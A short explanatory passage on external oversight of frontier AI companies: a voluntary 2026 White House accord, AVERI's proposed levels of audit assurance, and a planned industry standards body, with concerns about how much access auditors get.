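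So far, labs have made mostly voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has described its November assessments as part of meeting this commitment. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that gave its auditor poor access would face mainly public criticism.

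The word "audit" can also cover very different amounts of work. Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, founded an organisation called AVERI in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing AI companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's first proposal, written with 47 co-authors, set out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If a law or agreement requires an audit without specifying a level, a company could comply with a short visit and a few approved interviews.

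Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It could save each assessor from negotiating access separately and provide the standards that OpenAI says do not exist. But its founders would also have to meet its standards. If they control its budget and appoint its leaders, it may struggle to demand the access to staff and internal messages that OpenAI has so far refused.
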